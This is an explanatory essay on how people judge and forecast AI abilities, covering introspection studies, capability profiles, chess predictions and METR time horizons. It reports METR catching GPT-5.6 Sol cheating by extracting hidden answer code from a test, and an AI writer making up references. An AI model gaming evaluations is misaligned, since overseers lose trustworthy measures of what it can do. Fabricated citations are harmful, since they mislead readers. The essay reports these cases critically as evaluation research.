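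Another test concerned temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words. Some models can work out their own temperature after writing a sentence. But *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes a study by Song and others in which the answers followed the style of the text, not the real setting, and a different model did just as well from reading the same text.

Later results are mixed:

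- *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found that models trained to explain their own internal processing did so better than other models, including more capable ones.
- *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its answers helped to predict its behaviour more than explanations written by other models did.
- *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that leading models have some inside information about how they will behave.
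- *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two small models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their answers. Each improved, but a model trained on the same data about the other did equally well.
- *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) gave models a record of their own past behaviour and asked them to predict what they would do in new tests. Their predictions had an average correlation of only .19 with the results, while another model given the same record managed .28.

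The last result is the opposite of what Morris and colleagues found with people choosing homes, who did better than observers.

These studies measured different things, so their results don't necessarily contradict each other. A model may have an advantage when it explains patterns in its own network but not when it predicts its general habits. Some of the advantage may also come from similarity, since models in the study of trained explanations explained a network better the more they resembled it. A copy of the model might therefore do equally well without introspection. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on model internals, similarly reports that tools for interpreting a model's activity usually work better when researchers build them from that model instead of another.

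### Predicting success

For a language model, predicting whether it will succeed at a task is more useful in practice than predicting the second character of its output. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) found that every model tested was overconfident, though most predicted better than chance which tasks they would complete. Several leading models became more overconfident as they worked through long tasks. After seeing their own failures, some models lowered their estimates of success and made better decisions, but others did not.

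A model can predict its own performance on tasks better than chance without introspection, because it may have learned from its training text which kinds of task are hard. Its predictions would be evidence of introspection only if they beat those of another system that had as much information about the tasks and the model's past results.

*The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025) asked models to write a multiple-choice question that they would probably get wrong. Nearly all wrote factual questions that they clearly could answer. A person might find this task difficult too, but none of the responses mentioned that it might be impossible.

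### Whether more capable models report better

The evidence that self-reports improve with general ability is weak. Lindsey got the best results from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models in the study, but among the others, ability was not strongly related to success. Barkan and colleagues found that newer and larger models were generally no better at predicting which tasks they would complete, although newer Claude models did improve. The Self-Execution Benchmark found no consistent improvement with size either.

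Comparing models is difficult because they differ in training as well as ability. Gemma's detection rate rose almost sixfold when researchers removed its tendency to refuse, which presumably did not make it more intelligent. Llama 3.1 70B did better than Claude on a version of Lindsey's test. Singh and colleagues treat this as a reason to doubt the test, but it could mean that introspection and general ability are fairly separate. Most of these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, so they can't show how well the best current models would do.

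### How far this applies to other minds

If language models count as intelligent, the addition case is a counterexample to the claim that an intelligent being must know how its own intelligence works. Someone who denies that the models are intelligent can reject the counterexample, but then has less reason to treat a fluent explanation of one's own thinking as a sign of intelligence, because the models produce such explanations easily.

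The case also shows that a system can learn to give a plausible account of its own reasoning from how others explain theirs. Nisbett and Wilson thought people did much the same when they used shared theories to explain themselves. The models show that this is possible, but not that people do it. A model learns to talk about itself from what people have written, whereas a child can also compare her words with what she sees, feels and remembers.

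The models' failures also do not show that minds like theirs cannot report accurately on themselves. Developers mostly train models to give useful answers, not to describe their own processing correctly, and models got better at describing it when researchers trained them to. Something similar may be true of people. A ball player, for example, needs to catch the ball but gains very little from knowing how she does it.

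## Judging what an existing AI system can do

Language models give unreliable accounts of how they think, so people who want to know what a model can do usually watch it work. A lawyer might ask a model to explain a contract clause, see that it does this well, and then trust it to find relevant court cases. Her reasoning is:

1. This system explained the clause well.
2. People who can explain such a clause can usually find the relevant cases.
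3. So this system can probably find the relevant cases.

The second step is true, but it is about people, and the conclusion is about a machine.

### Why the inference works for people

People who are good at one task tend to be good at others, and people mostly find the same tasks hard. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, describe how people use these facts to judge each other, taking success at a hard task as strong evidence of high ability and failure at an easy task as strong evidence of low ability.

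Suppose you are hiring a bookkeeper, and half of the applicants are good. Good bookkeepers get a simple sum wrong 1% of the time, and bad ones 20%. If an applicant gets the sum wrong, the odds are 20 to 1 that they are bad. A wrong answer to a hard tax question is weaker evidence. If good bookkeepers get it wrong 60% of the time and bad ones 90%, the odds that an applicant who gets it wrong is bad are only 3 to 2.

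Now suppose you are choosing between computer programs, and good and bad ones all get simple sums wrong 5% of the time because of a quirk in how they read numbers. You can't use a wrong sum to tell which kind you have. The inference carries over to machines only if they find roughly the same things hard as people do and their abilities are correlated in roughly the same way. The answer also has to come from an ability rather than from having seen the question during training.

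Researchers disagree about how strongly machines' abilities correlate. The ADeLe Team, a group that develops tests for AI, pointed out in 2026 that one factor analysis of language models had found three underlying abilities, another had found one, and a similar method had found two. The findings differ partly because factor analysis finds only abilities on which the models differ, so the results change with each generation of models.

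Ordinary users seem more certain. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expected an AI system's abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they weren't.

### Generalising from one answer

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) measured how likely people think a model is to answer one question correctly after seeing its answer to another. They call this relationship the human generalization function.

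Each participant read a question and estimated the chance that a language model would get it right. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two benchmarks, on subjects from law to arithmetic. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. The researchers therefore trained a program to find pairs that would change people's estimates, and used more of those. They collected 18,972 examples.

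They used these examples to build a statistical model of how people revise their beliefs. The model predicted that people would revise an estimate 46% of the time after seeing a wrong answer and 32% of the time after seeing a right one.

A more capable model can perform worse in use if people generalise wrongly about what it can do. The researchers imagine two models that both do arithmetic perfectly. One can do nothing else. The other can also do multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable kind. Users correctly see that the weaker model is good only for arithmetic, so they give it 100 arithmetic problems and get 100 right answers. They assume that the stronger model can do any mathematics, so they give it 100 problems each in arithmetic, single-variable calculus and multivariable calculus, and get only 200 right answers out of 300.

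To see whether this happens with real models, Vafa and colleagues compared the beliefs that their statistical model predicted with the answers of eight language models. They scored each language model from 0 to 1 on how well the beliefs matched its performance. GPT-4, the most capable of the eight, scored highest when right and wrong answers counted equally. But it scored lowest when wrong answers had 99 times the weight of right ones, which suits a user who relies on a model only when at least 99% sure that it will answer correctly.

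That reversal is weaker evidence than it seems. In the high-stakes case, scores from 500 sampled pairs of questions ranged only from .379 for GPT-4 to .392 for Alpaca, a much smaller model. The difference is one or two percentage points of extra confidence in wrong answers. The beliefs were also predicted for people who had seen a single answer from an unnamed model, whereas real users can keep checking.

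Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with models from 2025 or 2026, which are far more capable than GPT-4. Other research suggests that people still generalise from themselves. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted the decisions GPT-4o would make on behalf of a human user. Their average predictions were much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose, as one would expect if they relied on mental simulation.

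However, models may be getting easier to predict. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) found that more capable models acted more consistently across settings, so researchers needed less information about a setting to predict what a model would do there. This finding is about which actions models take, not whether their answers are correct. If more capable models are also more consistent in how often they answer correctly, the lawyer's inference will become safer as models improve.

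### Whether machines find the same things hard

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024), Lexin Zhou and colleagues compared how hard people expected questions to be with the errors several families of models made on tasks including addition, anagrams and science questions. The models failed more often on questions that people expected to be harder, but they also made mistakes on easy ones, and people checking the answers didn't reliably catch them. As a result, no level of difficulty was low enough for people to safely rely on the answers. Older models had often avoided answering, whereas newer ones more often gave a plausible wrong answer.

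Dreyfuss and Raux gave ChatGPT 3.5 414 multiple-choice school mathematics problems. It got 82% right, compared with 67% for people, but it was no more likely to fail on problems that more people got wrong. Participants nevertheless expected it to do worse on those problems. Difficulty affected their predictions for ChatGPT about half as much as their predictions for a person, although it should not have affected their predictions for ChatGPT at all.

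To find out how much harm this mistake does, Dreyfuss and Raux asked people to assign 60 problems, one at a time, to either a human or an AI. Participants saw whether each answer was right, then chose who should do ten more problems of each type. The success rates were as follows:

| | Human | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Problems easy for people | 78% | 66% |
| Problems hard for people | 23% | 66% |

The best choice is to give the easy problems to the human and the hard ones to the AI, which averages 14.4 right answers out of 20, compared with 13.2 for giving everything to the AI. Yet 34% of participants gave the AI everything when it had a name and appeared to type its answers, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a plain "black box". Each group had fewer than 60 people, so these percentages are imprecise, but the comparison suggests that making a machine seem human encourages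 people to judge it as they would a human.

Human ideas of difficulty are still useful for judging newer models. In a 2025 study by Zhou and others, models up to OpenAI's o1 failed more often as questions became more demanding, when the researchers rated each kind of demand separately. So human expectations may fail to match model performance partly because people use one word, "hard", for questions that require obscure knowledge, long calculations or careful reading.

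### Two opposite mistakes

People can give a machine too much credit because its output looks human. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, call one version of this error "linguistic pareidolia", by analogy with seeing a face in a cloud. Until recently, only people produced long, relevant and original text, so readers learned to treat such text as a sign of human understanding. They may still do so when they know a machine wrote it. The inference is not always wrong, but fluent text is now much weaker evidence of understanding.

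People can also underestimate a machine because it isn't like them. The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf call this anthropocentric bias and describe two forms. In the first, people assume that a model that fails a test lacks the ability being tested, though something incidental may have caused the failure. In the second, people accept that a model succeeds but deny that it has the ability because it doesn't use the human method. They would say, for example, that a model didn't really add 36 and 59 if it reached 95 by combining an estimate of the sum with its last digit.

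Andrew Lampinen found a good example of an incidental failure. Earlier researchers had reported that language models were worse than people at sentences with nested clauses, such as "The dogs that the boy whom the teachers like feeds are hungry", where "are" has to agree with "dogs". But only the people had received instructions and practice. When Lampinen gave a model a short prompt with a few examples, it did better than the people had.

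If a system uses a different method from people, that can still be a reason to doubt what it can do. A program that adds by looking up sums in a table, for example, will fail on any sum that isn't in the table. But anyone can test for that failure by giving the program new sums, without asking how people add.

In *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing*, Cun, Ren and colleagues (2025) asked 129 participants to rate the logic of two texts on the same topic, without telling them that AI had written one. Seventy participants rated the AI text lower, 33 rated it higher and 26 rated them equal. Those who preferred the AI text praised its clear structure and evidence, while those who preferred the human text said that the AI text lacked reasoning and examples. Some readers praised the research the AI text cited, but the AI had made up the references. They credited it with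 supporting its claims because it looked well researched.

Cun and colleagues conclude that people's opinions of AI influenced their ratings. This is possible, since about nine in ten participants guessed correctly which text came from AI. But participants gave their opinions of AI writing in the same session as their ratings, so finding the text weak may have lowered their opinions. The experiment also used only one text of each type, so the human one may simply have been better. Researchers could separate these explanations by labeling texts "written by AI" at random.

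Participants who had first received some instruction in logic gave the human text an average rating of 3.78, compared with 4.20 from the other participants. The two groups gave the AI text similar ratings. The untrained readers may have been partly rewarding a natural, engaging style rather than a good argument.

Dreyfuss and Raux found that people also judge a machine by whether its mistakes look human. They showed parents conversations in which Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice, had misunderstood a question. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, for example, advice on where to install it is useless but understandable, whereas advice on baby food is bizarre. Parents who saw the more bizarre mistakes were 39% to 49% less likely to ask for a link to the chatbot, although other parents had rated both kinds of answer as equally useless. A person who made such a mistake would probably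 be a bad adviser, but Dewey usually gave very useful answers.

Slogans can encourage both mistakes. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, argues that calling a model "just autocomplete" confuses how developers trained it with what the finished product can do, especially once it can search the web or run programs. He also criticises publishers' policies that describe language models as "unable to replicate human creative and critical thinking", because they treat such thinking as all or nothing. Lin recommends asking which tasks a system can do reliably, separately from whether it has beliefs or desires.

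### Tests from animal and infant research

Psychologists who study animals and babies can't rely on what their subjects tell them, so they have long had to guard against both mistakes. In the early 1900s a horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with his hoof. Oskar Pfungst tested him with questioners who didn't know the answer, and Hans failed. He had been watching for tiny movements that questioners unknowingly made when he reached the right number. Pfungst's method was to think of another way the horse could have succeeded, then make it impossible.

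The same approach can reveal an ability that a poor test missed. In the 1990s Daniel Povinelli and Timothy Eddy found that chimpanzees would beg for food from a person with a bucket over her head about as readily as from one who could see them. This suggested that chimpanzees didn't understand seeing. But in 2000 Brian Hare and colleagues had chimpanzees compete for food, and low-ranking ones tended to go for the piece that a dominant rival couldn't see. Begging from people may have been the wrong situation for testing this ability.

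Researchers have tested language models in both of these ways. In 2023 Michal Kosinski reported that models could pass versions of the test in which Maxi looks for his chocolate where he left it. Tomer Ullman replied that small changes to such stories made GPT-3.5 fail. In one story, a bag full of popcorn is labelled "chocolate". When Ullman made the bag transparent, the model still answered that someone looking at it would believe it contained chocolate. Kosinski then made his test stricter. To solve each of 40 tasks, a model had to answer correctly about eight versions of the story, including some in which the character's belief was true. GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks. The stricter test rules out the simplest shortcuts, such as always naming the wrong contents, though a model could still have used subtler ones.

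Infants can't answer questions, so researchers often measure how long infants look at an event, because they are thought to look longer at things they didn't expect. The equivalent for a language model is the probability it gives to a sentence, which Siyuan Song and colleagues used to measure knowledge of grammar. Asking a model which sentence is correct tests its ability to answer questions about grammar as well as its knowledge of grammar.

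Another problem is that a model may have seen the test material before, and invented words can avoid this. In 1958 Jean Berko showed children a picture of a creature called a "wug", then a picture of two, and they said "wugs", a word they couldn't have memorised. *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026) used new verbs in a similar way. People who had met a verb in active sentences could also use it in passive ones, even without explicit evidence of what it meant. The language models behaved quite differently, and when they did generalise, they seemed to rely on similarity of meaning.

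*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) came close to the opposite conclusion, that similar wording is a better predictor of how models generalise than similar meaning is. The two papers tested different tasks, so both conclusions may hold for the tasks tested. Each gives a reason to distrust the lawyer's inference, which assumes that a model's skill carries over to new cases as a person's would.

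### Profiles of task demands

Controlled tests take a lot of work and usually cover one ability at a time. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, developed a broader method, which works as follows:

1. Rate what each question demands on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of natural science. On each scale, 0 means no demand and 5 means a demand of at least that level.
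2. Give the questions to a model and find, for each scale, the level at which it gets half of them right, using only questions whose other demands are no higher. That level is its ability.
3. Compare the model's abilities with the demands of a new question.

The researchers wrote instructions for rating questions and had GPT-4o use them to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Its ratings agreed well with those of five people on a sample of questions.

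Two of the scales cover what makes a question harder without requiring more of the usual abilities. One is how unusual the question is, since a model may have memorised a common one. The other is how much work it involves. A model that gets simple sums right 95% of the time will get ten in a row right only about 60% of the time, though none is harder than the others. The researchers also recorded how easily someone could guess the answer.

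The *Nature* version of *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (2026) shows how this can settle a dispute about whether a model can reason. One of DeepSeek's smaller models had abilities of 4.5 for quantitative reasoning, 4.3 for logic and 4.2 for inductive reasoning. Its scores differed widely across four benchmarks meant to test reasoning.

| Benchmark | Demands | Correct |
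|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Typically 2, 1 and 0 for the three kinds of reasoning | 90.5% |
| OlymMATH Easy | Less reasoning than OlymMATH Hard, otherwise similar | 61.8% |
| GPQA | Less reasoning than OlymMATH Easy, but more knowledge of science | 59.1% |
| OlymMATH Hard | Around 4, sometimes 5, for reasoning | 13.3% |

The profile shows that the model can reason up to a certain level, and that GPQA partly tests something other than reasoning. Someone who looked at only the first or only the last score might conclude simply that the model can reason or that it can't, respectively.

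To predict whether a model would answer a given question correctly, the researchers trained a simple program for each of 15 models, using the ratings of the questions and the model's record of right and wrong answers. Given one question that the model got right and one that it got wrong, the programs gave the first a higher chance of success about 84% of the time for new questions from familiar tasks, 81% for entirely new tasks and 75% for entirely new benchmarks. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. A model's average score on a benchmark is no better than guessing for this purpose, because it is the same for every question.

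The program's percentages were also realistic. When it gave questions a 70% chance of success, the model got roughly 70% of them right. The researchers also trained a language model to predict success from the text of the questions. On familiar tasks, it distinguished right from wrong answers as well as the program did, but it did worse on new tasks and much worse on new benchmarks. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) has since used the same ratings to estimate the risk of a wrong answer before a model responds.

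At 75% accuracy, the program still puts one pair in four in the wrong order, too many for a doctor deciding whether to trust a particular answer. On new benchmarks, accuracy fell most for models that reason step by step before answering, which are the most like today's leading systems. The study already had too few questions hard enough to show the limits of its strongest model, o1. The ADeLe Team, which includes the method's developers, acknowledges that much more powerful models and agents have appeared since.

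Zhou and colleagues also found that six of the ratings predicted success about as well as the full set. So accurate predictions don't show that a model has 18 separate abilities.

The method relies less on human analogy than the lawyer's inference does, because it estimates each model's abilities from that model's own results. But its scales still draw heavily on research into human abilities, although the researchers left out some abilities they considered uninformative about machines, such as working memory and processing speed. People also have to be able to understand and apply the ratings, so the ratings could miss something that is difficult only for machines, such as counting the letters in a word when a model receives text in chunks instead of letter by letter.

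## Predicting what AI systems will be able to do

People who want to know what an existing system can do are able to test it. Nobody can test a system that doesn't exist yet, so forecasters may seem to need a theory instead. The argument goes like this:

1. To predict when machines will be able to do a task, you have to know what the task requires.
2. If the task takes intelligence, knowing what it requires means understanding intelligence.
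3. People don't understand intelligence well enough.
4. So they can't predict when machines will be able to do such tasks.

Some well-known chess forecasts failed in ways that seem to support this. But forecasters can also extend a trend without knowing what a task requires.

### Forecasts about chess

Simon and Newell (1958), in *Heuristic Problem Solving*, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, and write music that critics valued. They also expected most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs or statements about programs. Simon had announced these predictions in a speech in November 1957.

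Simon and Newell based their predictions on a theory. Conversable Economist's *1957* (2020) quotes their claim to have "the elements of a theory" of how people solve problems by rules of thumb. They thought programmers could use this theory to give computers intuition and insight. They admitted there were still very few successful programs. One found proofs in logic, and another learned to tell the letter A from the letter O.

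Simon and Newell assumed that methods that worked on small problems would also work on large ones. But the number of possible sequences of moves in chess grows so fast that a program that can handle a small part of the game may be far from handling all of it. Deep Blue won in 1997, 40 years after their speech, and relied much more on fast search than they had expected.

When the philosopher William Rapaport emailed Simon about his predictions, Simon called them "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again (Rapaport and Simon, 1998, *citation needed for your prediction about chess*). That is generous, since he was right about what a machine could do but wrong about the date by a factor of four. David Levy, a strong chess player, did better with a more cautious forecast. In 1968 he bet that no program would beat him within ten years, and he won (Computer History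 Museum, *Levy's Bet*).

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought Simon and Newell had misunderstood how people play chess. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), he discussed a player who thought aloud while choosing a move. The player first said he noticed an undefended rook, and only then worked through possible moves one by one. Dreyfus called noticing the rook "zeroing in" and working through the moves "counting out". He thought people zero in by being vaguely aware of the whole board, and that programmers couldn't turn this into rules. He listed chess and go as "uncomputable games" and expected digital computers to make only limited progress with them.

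People later claimed that Dreyfus had said no computer would ever beat a ten-year-old. Martin and Williams (2025), in *What ChatGPT Still Can't Do (But We Might Do With It)*, trace this to his remark that one particular program had lost to a ten-year-old in 1960. Dreyfus accepted that a computer could in principle play chess by calculating every possibility. In Martin and Williams's reconstruction, he called chess uncomputable because he saw only three ways for a computer to play it well, and thought none of them would work in practice:

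- It could trace every possible game, which would take far too long.
- It could use a shortcut, like always leaving a multiple of three in the game with counters described earlier, but chess doesn't seem to have one.
- It could ignore unpromising moves by following experts' rules, but experts can't state what they go by.

Deep Blue used expert judgement in a way that isn't on this list. It stored 700,000 grandmaster games, and if a position had come up before, it favoured moves that had worked well for strong players. Its programmers could use the experts' judgement without asking them to explain it. Deep Blue also examined about 200 million positions a second, so it could search many moves that a grandmaster would dismiss at once. Dreyfus may have been right about how people play, but he was wrong to assume that a good program would need their judgement in the form of rules.

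He made a similar mistake about language. He classed translation between natural languages as completely beyond digital computers because the meaning of each word depends on the words around it. A program that needed exact meanings would have to determine what every other word meant before it could determine what any one of them meant. Language models run on digital computers and translate well. They refine their representations of the words over many layers of calculation, so they don't need to fix the meaning of one word first.

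Douglas Hofstadter made another famous guess about chess in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), a book about how minds could arise from mechanical rules. He thought any program that could beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence, and might say that it was bored with chess and wanted to talk about poetry. Davis points out in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* that Deep Blue couldn't answer whether a bishop on a black square might ever reach a white one. Hofstadter assumed that because people use general abilities to become good at chess, a machine would need them too.

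Davis, writing after Kasparov beat Deep Blue in 1996, partly defends Hofstadter. Kasparov won by stepping back from the game and working out the machine's weaknesses, which is the kind of ability Hofstadter considered central to intelligence. Davis may be right that the machine lacked something important, but Deep Blue won the rematch a year later without it.

Longreads' *The Man Who Would Teach Machines to Think* quotes Hofstadter as saying that Deep Blue's success revealed nothing about how people play chess. MIT Technology Review's *Higher Games* disagrees, arguing that Kasparov's brain may also have been searching through possibilities, though on very different hardware. By 2023 Hofstadter had changed his mind about AI more generally. He said in an interview that he had expected machines to take hundreds of years to approach the human mind, and that recent systems had shaken this belief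 and frightened him. Machines had kept succeeding at tasks he had thought were far out of reach. Forecasters can use a record like that without knowing what any of the tasks require.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, publishes one of the best-known trends. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. METR finds it by fitting a curve, which in simplified form is

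odds of success = (h / t)ᵏ

Here t is how long the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon, and k is how quickly the model's success falls off as tasks get longer. If h is 60 minutes and k is 1, the model has a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task, an 80% chance at a 15-minute task (odds of 4 to 1), and a 20% chance at a four-hour task (odds of 1 to 4). The model may take much more or less time than a person, because the horizon measures only how long people need.

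In METR's figures from January 2026, the horizon was about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (released in March 2023), 1 hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025), and 5 hours 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025). METR corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered recent values by up to 20%. If the horizon doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(m/d) in m months, so the forecast depends heavily on d, as the table shows.

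| Estimated doubling time | Source of the estimate | Horizon one year after Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | METR's 2025 paper, using models since 2019 | 18 hours |
| 4 months | Anthropic, June 2026 | 43 hours |
| 89 days | METR's January 2026 figures, using models since 2024 | 92 hours |

People who forecast from trends don't need a theory of intelligence, but they must decide which part of the past to extend. Someone who read METR's paper in March 2025 and extended its trend of doubling every seven months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have expected a time horizon of about two and a half hours that November. The actual horizon was more than twice as long. That error is large, but much smaller than Simon's or Hofstadter's.

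METR's test then began to run out of long tasks. Only 5 of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because a few successes or failures can change them greatly.

METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and caught it cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same basic software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended on how it counted the cheating attempts.

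| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

With a doubling every four months, going from 11.3 to 270 hours would take about a year and a half. METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. Excluding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

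More tasks would narrow the confidence intervals, but which row of the table to use depends on what someone wants to know. A company that wants working software should count a stolen answer as a failure. Someone worried about models getting around restrictions might see it as evidence of a different ability.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based partly on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and partly on the long-term trend. This was a sensible way to interpret a bad measurement. But because the conclusion relied on the trend, it isn't new evidence that the trend continued.

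### What a trend in scores leaves out

A forecaster can predict an overall score correctly and still be surprised by what a system can do. In 2022 Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic pointed out that a language model's average error at predicting text falls smoothly and predictably as the model gets larger, while particular abilities can appear abruptly. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of three-digit additions right. The 13-billion-parameter version got 8%, and the 175-billion-parameter version got 80%.

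Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring. Suppose a model has to get four digits right to be marked correct. If it gets each digit right half the time, independently, it will score about 6%. At 95% per digit, it will score 81%. Someone tracking single digits would have seen steady progress. Tracking smaller steps like this helps with abilities that people have already thought of testing, but it would not have helped a forecaster who had never thought of giving a text predictor arithmetic problems.

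Trends also apply only to the kinds of task that were tested. Results on METR's tasks can't be used to predict when robots will be able to tidy kitchens, one of the everyday physical skills that Moravec's paradox is about.

Even within software, a score may be a poor guide to how useful a system is. In 2025 METR asked 16 experienced programmers to do 246 tasks on projects they knew well, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI tools. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted that the tools would cut the time by 38% or 39%. Instead, the programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, even though models' test scores were rising quickly at the time. The tasks METR uses to test models are mostly self-contained and scored automatically, whereas these programmers were working on large projects with standards that nobody had fully written down. The tools were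 from early 2025, and METR said a year later that newer ones were probably speeding programmers up.

### How recorded forecasts turned out

Famous predictions are a poor sample because people remember the ones that were badly wrong. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* notes that people often call AI progress fast but seldom say how fast, or whether anyone predicted it. To find out, researchers need forecasts recorded in advance.

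One set of forecasts comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022, with 169 participants. Some were experts in subjects such as AI and nuclear war, and others were superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting world events. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* notes that AI scores rose faster than participants expected. For example, an AI system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the typical superforecaster had expected in 2035 and the typical expert in 2030.

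The Forecasting Research Institute now regularly surveys a panel of experts and superforecasters. In late 2025 it asked them to predict the best AI score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a benchmark of very difficult programming problems. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The panel disagreed widely, and a quarter of the superforecasters had predicted at least 60% by 2030.

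This error is less dramatic than it looks. The benchmark's problems change over time, so later systems may score lower on harder sets. A reader commenting on the institute's report also pointed out that the set had only 15 problems. By the reader's count, GPT-5.2 had solved five, while four earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems in total. The median expert's forecast of 14% for 2026 is equivalent to about two problems, three fewer than GPT-5.2 solved. On a set this small, a score of 33% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 15% to 58%.

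Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level mathematics problems, rose much further. When Epoch launched it in July 2025, the best system solved about 5% of the problems. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026, and that Epoch declared the test could no longer distinguish the best systems. In 2024, the mathematician Terence Tao looked at some of the hardest problems in an earlier, easier version of FrontierMath and expected AI to take at least several years to solve them.

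These two scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch revised the test between them. It had found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and the corrected Tier 4 had only 43 problems. But even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems were impossible to get right, a perfect system could have scored 58%, so most of the rise must be real.

People can also mispredict a system's progress by extending its scores in a straight line. Suppose a system's odds of solving a problem start at 1 to 19 and double every two months. Its score rises from 5% to about 10% in the first two months, so someone drawing a straight line would predict 37% after 14 months. The odds by then would be 128 to 19, a score of 87%.

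Other forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon far surpass people. It was meant to be specific enough to check, and when the group graded its predictions for 2025, it found that measured progress had been roughly two-thirds as fast as projected. That is still fast, so this result alone gives little support to people who expected slow progress.

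In a survey of 413 forecasters, some predictions about AI were too high and others too low. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that scores on Cybench, a test of hacking skill, rose faster in 2025 than the forecasters' combined prediction. Several of the group's staff ranked highly overall but did worst on questions where they had expected faster progress in software engineering or AI research. Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, reports that one participant's forecasts were somewhat too high for benchmarks and much too low for AI companies' revenue.

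Since then, most mistaken forecasts have underestimated progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress up to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, but AI experts and Todd himself had underestimated it too. Leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. Todd estimates that what they expected within six months took between 6 and 18 months. The forecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel seem to have noticed their mistake. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that by spring 2026 they expected AI to have a greater impact than they had expected nine months earlier.

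### Why the forecasts were wrong

Dreyfus and Hofstadter went wrong because they misjudged what chess requires. A poor understanding of intelligence explains their errors well, but what they mainly failed to understand was how many different methods can produce the same performance. They knew a good deal about how people think, and this knowledge misled them. It is less clear how far a poor understanding of intelligence explains Simon's error. With a better theory, he might have foreseen that small successes wouldn't scale up, but to get the date right he would also have had to predict 40 years of progress in computer hardware.

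The institute's experts made a different kind of mistake. They overestimated how long machines would take to solve hard programming problems, but didn't claim that machines couldn't solve them. Someone with a complete theory of intelligence could have made the same mistake if they didn't know how much companies would spend on computing, or which training methods engineers would get to work.

Two of the results fit this explanation. Company leaders, who know their own firms' plans and budgets, came closest in Todd's comparison. The forecaster at Planned Obsolescence was further off about revenue, which depends on customers and prices as well as on what AI can do. But company leaders also have a financial reason to be optimistic, and anyone who is always optimistic will seem to forecast well when progress is fast. The revenue forecasts, meanwhile, came from only one person.

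Some of the errors may come from people's general difficulty in predicting quantities that grow by doubling. In 1975 Willem Wagenaar and Sabino Sagaria showed people series of numbers that grew this way and asked them to predict later values. Most guessed far too low. If the same difficulty affects forecasts of AI, we should expect people to make the same kind of error when predicting the early spread of a disease.

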